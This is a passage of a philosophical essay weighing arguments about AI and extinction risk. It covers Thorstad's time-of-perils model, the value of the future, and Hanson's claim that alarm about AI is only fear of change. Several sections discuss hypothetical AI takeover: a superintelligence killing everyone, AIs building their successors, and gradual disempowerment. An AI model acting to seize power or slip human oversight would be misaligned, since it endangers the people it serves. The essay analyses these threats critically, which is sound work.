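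These beliefs are consistent with one another, but they justify building AI only if the claim about risk is true. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but it does not follow that careful ones can make it small. If they can't, a company that races to the front to set a good example mainly makes everyone else race too. Amodei partly concedes this point, acknowledging that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

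Amodei's lead in the AI race also invites a suspicion like Gleiberman's. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. As with Gleiberman, the answer affects whom to trust with the decision but does not change how large the danger is. Amodei does ask for outside control, including legislation on risk assessment, testing and the speed of AI development.

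Anthropic has shown some willingness to slow down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Avery Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he thinks it would take a year or two to greatly reduce the risk, and he looks to governments and rival companies to bring about the rest of the delay.

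## Does the case against extinction depend on optimism about the far future?

The calculation that justified waiting millions of years for a little more safety assumed that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the present danger, and that this future will be good. Someone who doubts either assumption can still want to prevent extinction, but will need other reasons and may give it less priority.

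### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, tests the first assumption with a model from Toby Ord. He argues that a high estimate of existential risk usually weakens the case for action, though many people who call for action put the risk this century at around 20 per cent and think such a high figure strengthens their case. He accepts his opponents' ethics for the sake of argument, including the view that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count fully, both in this paper and in *High risk, low reward*, the 2023 version in a philosophy journal.

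In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value follows extinction. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects as before, which are worth *V*. Therefore

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

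Surviving this century is worth *v* + *V*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The answer does not depend on *r*. When *r* is higher, the same proportional cut removes more risk, but the future is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly. If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v* and surviving this century is worth 5*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, for a gain of 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the future is worth 49*v* and surviving this century is worth 50*v*, but the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth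 less when the risk is higher.

Thorstad then changes the model in his opponents' favour. He first supposes that an action cuts the risk by a tenth in this and every future century. At a risk of 20 per cent, this would still gain only five-ninths of *v*. He also lets the value of a century grow over time. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk, but much more for people who think the risk is low.

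Faster growth could make the stakes enormous even if the risk stays high. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that a century of human life might eventually be worth more than a billion times the present one, because people now use so little of the sun's energy. If value rose that much straight after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 80 million *v*, even with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century. But this argument relies on optimism about growth, which is even bolder than optimism about safety.

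The change that Thorstad considers most promising is the "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose that two centuries at 20 per cent are followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent per century for ever. A future at the lower risk is worth 999*v*, and the chance of reaching it is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), so it contributes about 639*v*. The two dangerous centuries contribute 1.44*v*, for a total of about 641*v*. Surviving the first century is now worth 801*v*, so a one-tenth cut in its risk gains about 16*v*, or 160 times as much as before. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for this case, but his own table gives 16. The higher figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01 per cent.)

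Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if risk is 20 per cent during the perilous period:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1 per cent | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01 per cent | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The length of the perilous period matters as much as the safety that follows. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should make a great effort to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

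When the dangerous period is short, pessimism about the present does strengthen the case for action. If the risk were only 2 per cent in each of the two dangerous centuries, the one-tenth cut would gain about 2*v* instead of 16*v*. The case for enormous stakes is therefore strongest for people who expect high risk this century and low risk in the centuries after it.

### Why risk might fall

Sagan and Ord say that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and they hope the danger will pass when wisdom catches up. Ord lists "civilizational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this hope short on detail and tries to estimate what unity could achieve. If a country contains 5 per cent of the world's people, a government that cares only about its own citizens already has a twentieth of the reason to prevent extinction that a world government would have. Uniting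 the world could therefore make safety at most twenty times as important to the government in charge. For India or China, with over 15 per cent each, the factor is less than seven. Thorstad thinks this is far too little. But the estimate covers only how much a government would care about preventing extinction. A single government would also have no rivals to fight or race against, and that might reduce the danger by a larger factor.

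Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason for hope. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally will spend more and more on safety. In his model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas engineered diseases and rogue AI come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries also have a motive to leave the expense of global safety to one another.

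Space settlement would let humanity survive the loss of a planet. Thorstad accepts that this would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, and the risk from all causes at 1 in 6. A superintelligence that could take control of all life on Earth would hardly be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Colonies light years apart might be safer, but Thorstad expects them to come many millennia too late.

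A forum reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that only a few settlements would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and might cut off all communication, which would protect them from hostile software and dangerous ideas. A reader objected that a machine able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach the colonies too, since present spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. That seems right for the solar system, so the hope that some settlements would survive depends on reaching other stars and on Thorstad's point about timing.

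Many of Thorstad's opponents put most of their hope in superintelligence, but he leaves it out of both versions of the paper, explaining in a footnote that it would take too long to discuss. A second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a dangerous condition does, from transition risks, which people run once. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year with the weapons brings another chance of using them. Creating superintelligence may be a transition risk, and a benign system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might then suppress the other dangers. The post suggests a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Its author called the figure a subjective judgement when asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 per cent.

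Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the probability is above 50 per cent. *Duration of the time of perils*, an entry in a forum wiki, reproduces his reasons. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation could make people immune to biological attack, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. It is unclear whether such police would be desirable, since a system that could enforce a good policy for that long could also enforce a bad one.

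*Charting the precipice*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, divides the AI version of the hypothesis into 18 premises, including that aligned AI can solve the other risks and keep them solved. It suggests that a low credence in the hypothesis as a whole is reasonable. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and all were independent, the chance that all 18 were true would be under 2 per cent. As with More's eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, though, the length of the list is weak evidence against the conclusion. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that some of the premises may be unnecessary.

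### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that we don't need to show that the time of perils is likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless an equally large danger on the other side cancels them. The strength of this argument depends on how safe the later centuries are. A 1 per cent credence in the version with a later risk of 0.1 per cent adds only 0.16*v* to the value of a one-tenth cut. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the cut would be worth about 16,000*v*, and a 1 per cent credence would add 160*v*. Chappell's argument therefore requires a 1 per cent credence in almost perfect safety.

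In a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would give reducing the risk astronomical value. But he denies that people may assume such a probability without argument. In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), he points out that the strong version is demanding, since it requires that risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. He compares it with a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which all future people are held captive and made to listen to Christmas music forever. The stakes would be vast, but nobody has given a reason to believe it. Thorstad also warns that relying on small probabilities reduces the advantage they are meant to protect. If preventing extinction looks 10¹⁵ times better than the best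 alternative, a credence of one in 100,000 leaves a factor of 10¹⁰, and doubts about ethics and the quality of the future reduce it further.

Chappell replies that Thorstad treats his own starting probabilities as the neutral ones. Chappell is more convincing on the comparison with carols, because Shulman has described ways risk could fall and nobody has described a way carols could become compulsory. But Shulman's account gives less reason to think that risk would never rise again, and most of the value depends on risk staying low.

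Other critics say that a constant risk is implausible in any case, because if people are still here in 80 centuries, the risk was probably low all along. This is true, but it supports the case less than it seems to. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent for ever or 0.1 per cent for ever. The expected future is then worth about 500*v*. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains only 0.1*v* in either world, so the expected gain is also 0.1*v*. Multiplying the average risk removed by the average value of surviving gives about 5*v*, which is fifty times too much. One participant in the forum discussion described this mistake as "borrowing" the risk from vulnerable worlds and the long future from safe ones. This century's safety becomes more valuable only if the risk declines over time within a single world.

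The risk could fall gradually. A commenter on Chappell's post worked out that the expected value of the future would be unlimited if the risk shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. For example, it might be 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 the next and 1 in 7 the one after. If every century is worth *v*, the expected total grows without limit but extremely slowly, and the first million centuries contribute only about 49*v*. If the *n*th century is instead worth *n* times *v*, they contribute about 4 million *v*.

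### Would the future be good?

A long future makes extinction worse only if the future is good. If every later century in the example with two perilous centuries is as bad as the first two are good, the one-tenth cut in risk loses about 16*v* instead of gaining 16*v*.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. For people who exist, pain is bad and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. A person who comes into existence therefore suffers pains that were better avoided, and enjoys pleasures that nobody would have missed. Benatar accepts the consequence that a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than no life at all.

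Benatar supports this with some common beliefs. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but few think they have a duty to create happy children. People grieve for those who suffer in distant countries, but nobody grieves for the happy people who could have lived on an empty island. These beliefs have other explanations, such as that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit. Benatar also compares Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, with Healthy, who never falls ill but can't recover quickly. The ability to recover quickly is good for Sick but gives Sick no advantage over Healthy. The comparison is unconvincing, because quick recovery is useful only for getting rid of something bad, whereas pleasure seems good in itself.

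Benatar concludes that it would be better for humanity to die out sooner rather than later. But he wants people to bring this about by not having children, and he thinks killing wrongs people who already exist and have an interest in continuing to live. Someone who accepts his view could therefore oppose an engineered plague as firmly as anyone else.

Suffering-focused views are less sweeping. They prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, but differ in how much. A future with fifty units of happiness for every unit of suffering is good if the two count equally and bad if suffering counts a hundred times as much. In the extreme version, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who held this view and had a weapon that could destroy humanity painlessly would have a duty to use it. But most suffering-focused writers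 reject violence and try to improve the futures in which humanity survives. David Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering through technology, is a negative utilitarian.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defended the more hopeful estimate in a 2018 essay, *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*. They concede that projecting present welfare into space cannot settle the matter, since it is unclear whether the lives of humans, farmed animals and wild animals are good overall when taken together. Their main argument is that future agents with advanced technology will arrange the world largely as they prefer, and that their preferences are more likely to resemble ours than to be the opposite. Much present suffering is a by-product of getting something else that people want, such as cheap meat, and better technology could supply the meat without farming animals.

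They add that survival keeps options open, since later generations could still decide against spreading through space if they learned it would be a mistake. If humanity went extinct, another species or an extraterrestrial civilisation might settle the same region and treat it worse. Finally, many precautions against extinction also reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes, which could leave behind a more brutal civilisation.

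The argument from options is weaker than the argument from power, because a society is least likely to stop itself when its values are bad, which is when stopping would matter most. The argument from power is also incomplete, because agents can get exactly what they want and still cause immense suffering to beings they do not care about.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis doubts that the expected value of humanity's expansion is highly positive. People have used their growing power to farm tens of billions of land animals a year, many in terrible conditions, and future people might treat far greater numbers of digital minds the same way. Anthis distinguishes "population risks", which affect how many individuals the future contains, from "quality risks", which affect how well their lives go, and he wants longtermists to move effort from the first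 to the second. He does not recommend extinction. His doubts are a reason to value survival less, but they rest on the history of one species that still depends on animals for much of its food, and it is hard to know how far that history applies to future people who no longer need animals.

### Survival and flourishing

William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, separates the two concerns by treating the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. MacAskill calls the second factor flourishing. It is 1 for the best future that people could feasibly achieve and 0 for a future no better than extinction.

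Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and flourishing is 0.1. The future is then worth 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02, while raising flourishing to 1 would bring it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. On these figures, the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of extinction. But it may be much harder to solve, and the result depends mostly on the figure of 0.1.

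MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure by arguing that an excellent future is a narrow target. A rich, free and peaceful society could still lose most of what was possible through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or wasting the resources of other star systems. If the value of the future is the product of five factors and society gets each half right, it achieves only about 3 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 50 per cent if the factors are added. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether the factors multiply, and people's intuitions about this are weak. MacAskill also relies, as in *Against Maxipok*, on the belief that people can make lasting improvements now.

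Thorstad's model applies to this programme too. An improvement in humanity's values lasts only as long as humanity does, so if every century carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the improvement would help for about five centuries on average. The case for improving the far future therefore depends on that future being long, as does the case for preventing extinction, but it requires less optimism about how the future will go by default.

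### People now alive

Extinction by catastrophe would kill more than eight billion people. Reducing its probability from 20 to 18 per cent would save more than 160 million lives in expectation, without counting anybody born later. If the risk were only 1 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would still save more than eight million. Thorstad himself accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost even when we count only people alive today.

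Shulman makes the same case in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. He thinks people can reduce the chance of a disaster that kills billions at a reasonable cost, and gives the successful American programme to track asteroids as an example. US regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that standard, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth over $3 trillion to the United States, counting only its own 340 million or so citizens.

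This reason requires no view about the far future, but it does not always favour caution. Counting only existing people also led Bostrom to accept considerable risks in launching superintelligence. Nor does the reason explain why extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity, but it is only about 1 per cent worse if we count only present lives.

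Some of the missing difference may lie in what people are doing now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan but everyone on Earth will die soon afterwards. He thinks much of what they value, from cancer research to teaching and composing, would seem pointless, because these activities are parts of something they expect others to continue. A person can have this reason for preventing extinction while believing only that the next few generations will live tolerably and take up some of the work. The reason is weaker if the successors are like those in the opening case, who have no music and would have no use for an unfinished symphony.

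## Is fear of strange futures only fear of change?

The beings in the opening case are healthy and happy, and intelligent life has survived in them. Someone who is still alarmed by them cannot cite extinction or suffering as the reason, so critics suspect that the alarm is only a dislike of change. No single writer states this suspicion as a complete argument, but the following reconstruction covers most versions of it.

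1. Alarm at a strange future is justified only if that future fails to meet a standard that people have good reason to apply to it.
2. Any such standard either comes from what people now have or value, or binds every possible being.
3. People have no good reason to judge the future by what they now have or value, since their ancestors could have condemned the present on the same grounds.
4. People have no good reason to judge it by standards that bind every possible being, since nobody has shown that there are any.
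5. So alarm at a strange future is unjustified.

Traditionalism is judging a future by how much it preserves of what people now have or value. Normativism is the belief that some standards of value or reason apply to every future being. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to stay alarmed has to reject one of them. Premises 3 and 4 are both open to dispute, since some philosophers defend attachment to existing things and others defend standards for all minds.

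Premise 2 is also doubtful. People who hate suffering judge the future by a value they hold now, but they do not ask the future to resemble the present. A world of beings they could not recognise would satisfy them, as long as nobody in it suffered. If this counts as traditionalism, then rejecting traditionalism means rejecting every judgement of the future based on people's own values, including the hopeful ones. If it doesn't count, the argument has left out an option.

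Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with ancestors in premise 3. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson has developed that comparison in detail. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that most of what troubles people about AI would trouble them about the future "even without AI", though he does not defend the whole argument.

### Human descendants may be strange too

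In 2023 Hanson argued that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits from ours, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. In the language of AI research, they will be "unaligned" with us. His argument assumes that humans are culturally plastic, because anthropologists have found people living by enormously varied values. It also assumes that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

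*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defended this picture. In one, Hanson says the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. At fifty times that pace, it would double in under four months, and if culture kept up, one decade would bring as much cultural change as 500 years do at the present rate. People now alive might then have to share the world with descendants who were very strange to them and more powerful. Hanson hopes the older minds could retire peacefully and live off their investments, but he does not count on it.

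Hanson compares this future with the AI scenario that frightens people most, in which a single machine rapidly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. In that scenario, the descendants are made of metal and mathematics, the change comes faster, and a lone machine is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson doubts that the material matters much and thinks the speed is implausible. When he asked people why they feared unaligned AIs more than unaligned humans, most assumed that future humans would share more of our values, but could say little about why.

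The AI researcher Katja Grace, in Lantz's paraphrase, suggests that only surface values have changed much, and that core values such as enjoying one's experiences have stayed the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He says they would also have been appalled that we neglect their gods and family lines, talk back to authority, and put romance above family duty. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that an ancient Greek who recovered from the shock would welcome our longer lives and better health, and would on reflection endorse most of the moral changes too, including the end of slavery. Hanson replies that people rarely change their values because of arguments, and that their attitudes shift when their circumstances do.

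Hanson and Mowshowitz could both be right, because what causes values to change doesn't determine whether the change is good. Even if economic pressures did more than moral argument to end slavery, an ancient Greek could still come to see that slavery was wrong. Value drift here means change that a population's earlier members would not endorse even after reflection. Hanson's list shows that values have changed a great deal, but not how much of that change was value drift.

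His comparison also depends on how fast a world without AI would change. A fiftyfold acceleration would probably require AI, or something close to it such as uploaded human minds. If human values might change as much in a few decades with AI as they would in thousands of years without it, people have a reason to worry about AI sooner.

### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson also thinks that AIs will be less alien than people fear. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he accuses the worriers of "othering" AIs, or marking them out as a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which ignorance about future AIs makes worse. He expects many organisations to supply competing AIs under ordinary law. He thinks these suppliers will test their products closely because they have to pay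 for any damage, and that customers will prefer AIs that behave well.

In August 2023, Hanson added a biological argument in the Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. In this sense, he argues, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, and a taste for music and liberty, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson therefore counts AIs as our descendants. Natural selection favours instincts that promote one's descendants, even very different ones, so he considers it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs for being strange.

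Hanson illustrates the mistake by imagining a ban on leaving Earth, imposed because settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed behind and might even kill them. He replies that no space settlers exist yet to be anyone's rivals, and that any future settlers will be descendants of people on Earth. He also thinks of AIs as descendants, who will settle the space of possible minds.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in another of the conversations, that people cannot learn from evolution which kinds of partiality they ought to have. This seems right, since natural selection also favours people who leave as many descendants as possible, and few of us think we have a duty to do that. Hanson's broad definition of genes creates a further problem, because an AI trained on human writing might inherit human cunning and none of human kindness, and it would still count as a descendant.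 Kinship alone is therefore not enough for people to decide whether to welcome such descendants. They also need to know which traits the AIs have inherited.

### Does the case against AI prove too much?

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises its core arguments as follows. Even if we know that evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that natural selection would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. So nobody can predict what the AIs that people start today will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and killing us would help them get most of the things they could want. Joyful or otherwise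 valuable states of mind are also rare among possible minds, so these AIs will probably not have them.

Hanson objects that this reasoning applies to any descendants whom training or selection has changed, including human ones. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what the big group will want, so by the same logic we should expect it to kill us and should prevent it from ever existing. Since that conclusion is absurd, Hanson thinks the reasoning must be faulty, and he gives three likely reasons. Joy may be common among minds. Past training may predict at least something about later behaviour. And people may be able to keep watching AIs and rewarding good behaviour for a long time, instead of losing all influence after the start.

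Some people told Hanson that AIs would change faster than other descendants. He answered that human culture could change fast too, and that he saw no reason to measure change by the clock instead of by the number of events the creatures live through. Others said that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs, and he answered that culture makes humans quite pliable. This second answer is weak because every culture that anthropologists have studied consists of people with much the same kind of brain. Anthropology shows the range of desires such a brain can learn, but it is poor evidence about minds without one. Hanson's comparison would become stronger if people redesigned their brains or turned themselves into software.

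He has a stronger case when he doubts that training predicts nothing. In the forum discussion of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argues that the taste for ice cream was predictable. Animals need to detect useful things such as rich food, but evolution makes their detectors only as precise as they had to be in the past, so the detectors also respond to imitations. Erich Grunewald replies that this explanation works for ice cream but not for a peacock's tail, poetry, monasticism or chess. If Grunewald is right, developers could know that training will misfire without knowing how, which would help them only a little in practice.

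Another participant, Vasco Grilo, quotes an article by Maarten Boudry that compares AIs to dogs. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce, and people likewise decide which AIs companies develop and release. The comparison holds only while humans do the selecting, so it becomes less reassuring as AIs do more of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei reported in 2026 that this was already beginning.

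### Asking the ancient Greeks

In an essay replying to the charge of othering, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that people who worry about AI fear an uncontrolled other, but denies that such fear is always a vice. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you have good reason to worry when Bob gains power. The people who worry about AI also don't object to silicon as such, since Yudkowsky and others like him would gladly count happy digital minds as morally important.

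Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson's forecast is correct, and that future humans, left to themselves, will create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to seek more influence over how human values change, but no new reason to worry less about AI. Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of treating two similar dangers differently, and they can respond by taking both seriously.

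Hanson's appeal to the past is harder to dismiss. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not stop later people from acquiring un-Greek values, so it seems unfair to stop our descendants from acquiring new ones. Carlsmith thinks our gladness is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad that they were created rather than somebody with different values. If people carelessly created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered. Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek.

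If someone could have explained to Aristotle why nobody is by nature another person's property, and he had come to agree, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, history would support leaving room for moral progress, but not accepting changes that we would reject after reflection. Hanson, however, denies that reason has had much to do with how values change. If the Greeks would have remained horrified by our world however long they thought about it, then they had every reason, by their own standards, to prevent it, and their failure to do so is a poor model for us.

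This undermines premise 3, which assumes that our ancestors would have been wrong to condemn the present. If they would have changed their minds on reflection, they were wrong about what their own values implied, and we can avoid the same error by reflecting. If they wouldn't have, it is unclear in what sense they were wrong, unless some standard binds both them and us, and premise 4 rejects such standards.

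Carlsmith's test is hard to apply because people can get used to a world without having good reason to approve of it. Aaronson imagines Plato spending a decade in the present until it seems ordinary to him. That would show that Plato could adapt, but people can adapt to prison too. Steve Fuller's standard of success, that people change their values enough to see a result as positive, has the same weakness. To be convincing, Plato's reflection would have to include reasons he could have recognised before he arrived.

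Hanson also thinks that controlling our descendants' values is neither feasible nor fair. Parents raise their children to resemble them, but they also let the children choose some of what they become. Carlsmith replies that causing one person to exist rather than another is not brainwashing anyone. But he acknowledges that brainwashing is a more serious concern with AI training, which does not create a mind from scratch. He also admits that trying to control future people's values at all makes him somewhat uncomfortable, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to this.

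Hanson's stronger argument is about feasibility. He expects that any lasting control over values would require a world government with dangerous powers. He also fears that people frightened of change would keep humanity in the solar system forever, slowly decaying. If forced to choose, he would rather see very strange descendants fill the nearest million galaxies. This is a serious reason not to try to stop change, but someone could agree that prevention would do too much harm and still think that the future Hanson accepts would be terrible.

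Control could also preserve the wrong values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a population's norms evolve when its members frequently use AI. It highlights the risk of "value lock-in" when the values guiding the AI do not adapt. For example, an assistant aligned with Athenian opinion in Aristotle's time would have helped keep slavery socially acceptable. Carlsmith wants to leave room for any change that people would endorse on reflection, so his proposal differs both from traditionalism and from letting competition determine values.

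### Changing values and killing people

Someone can accept that their great-grandchildren will have strange morals and still object to being murdered. The feared AI takeover would kill everyone, and the wrong done to people now alive does not depend on how strange the killers are. The numbered argument therefore does not apply to such a takeover. Aaronson distinguishes wanting one's own group to dominate from wanting it to survive, and thinks many more people, including moral philosophers, would accept the second wish.

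Lantz thinks people who worry about existential risk fear catastrophes more than drift. He compares the catastrophes to rocks in front of a canoe, as opposed to distant shores. A civilisation might drift into a condition it can never leave, and Lantz notes that Hanson himself fears one of these, a world that has permanently forbidden expansion into space.

Hanson answers that human descendants might kill their elders too, and that law protects people more than affection does. In the April essay, he observes that working adults could in principle kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and social disapproval, and because one successful grab would make it easier for others to rob them later. AIs would have similar incentives. He told Aaronson that people moving to a foreign country should care more about whether it has stable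 laws and respects property than whether its inhabitants share their values.

Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to consider the culture as well as the current laws, because each shapes the other. Carlsmith similarly doubts that the incentives now protecting humans would still work if AIs had most of the hard power. The comparison with retirees also omits an important incentive. Workers benefit from a rule that protects the old because they expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become human.

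Another objection to the takeover story is that AIs might never act as one bloc. Intelligent people could in theory unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have rival interests and little sense of belonging to a group. If AIs have equally varied aims, future struggles for power might have both humans and AIs on each side. This objection weakens any prediction that treats all AIs as a single agent, but it is less reassuring about thousands of copies of one system, which could have far more in common than intelligent people do. Humans could also be casualties of a conflict among AIs that had nothing against them.

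Human and AI-driven change may also differ in what limits them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting them. Until now all of these variants have needed human hosts, which has limited the most harmful ones, though imperfectly. A cult that killed all its members, for instance, would die out with them. If AIs could carry a culture by themselves, it could spread even if it were fatal to humans. Hanson's 100,000 years of cultural change all took place while culture needed human hosts, so they are a doubtful guide to what would happen if it didn't.

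### A good future would also be strange

Alarm about AI does not seem to be only fear of strangeness, since Yudkowsky, who is among the most alarmed, imagines a good future as an unfamiliar one. In *Eutopia is Scary*, published in January 2009, he asks what Benjamin Franklin would think of the early twenty-first century. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He expects a successful future to have the same effect on us, even if it has no hidden flaw, "because it is better".

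Yudkowsky tested this by inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. He had always loved science as public knowledge, so he made discussing it in public rude, like revealing the ending of a film. He also got rid of textbooks, since they took the fun out of discovery. To his surprise, the result attracted him so much that he had to resist it, and he began to wonder whether his earlier, more reassuring proposals suited only people who live in constant danger of death. "So long as no one dies permanently", he was "leaning in favor of a loud and scary Future".

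Yudkowsky developed the exercise in *Building Weirdtopia*, which he wrote the same month. Because utopias and dystopias both confirm their authors' existing moral opinions, he asked readers to also imagine a "weirdtopia", a world that would violate those opinions and yet arguably be better than the utopia. One reader proposed a society that admires people who live comfortably by their wits with very few possessions, and so regards wealth as a kind of cheating. In the same essay, Yudkowsky classed a universe being turned into paperclips by a badly designed AI as a dystopia. So at least one of the people most alarmed about AI does not treat strangeness itself as the danger.

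Yudkowsky adds that most possible changes make things worse, and that shocking people does not prove that an idea is right. The way he changed his mind about textbooks shows how hard Carlsmith's test is to apply. He may have discovered a merit in secret science, or he may have spent so long imagining it that it stopped bothering him.

Hanson is probably right about the psychology of many other people. In his experience, audiences are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. *Visualizing Utopia* describes a similar pattern, in which a utopia close to the status quo sounds pleasant but uninspiring, while a radical one sounds more "perfect" but also more frightening. If sufficiently strange futures frighten people whether they are good or bad, the fear is poor evidence of which kind a future is, and people still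 have to examine what it contains.

### Hanson's own alarm

Hanson himself has since become alarmed about changing values. In an April 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he began with the common experience of old people who find that even their society's deepest values have changed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him describing his deep love for his culture and how "very betrayed and adrift" he now feels.

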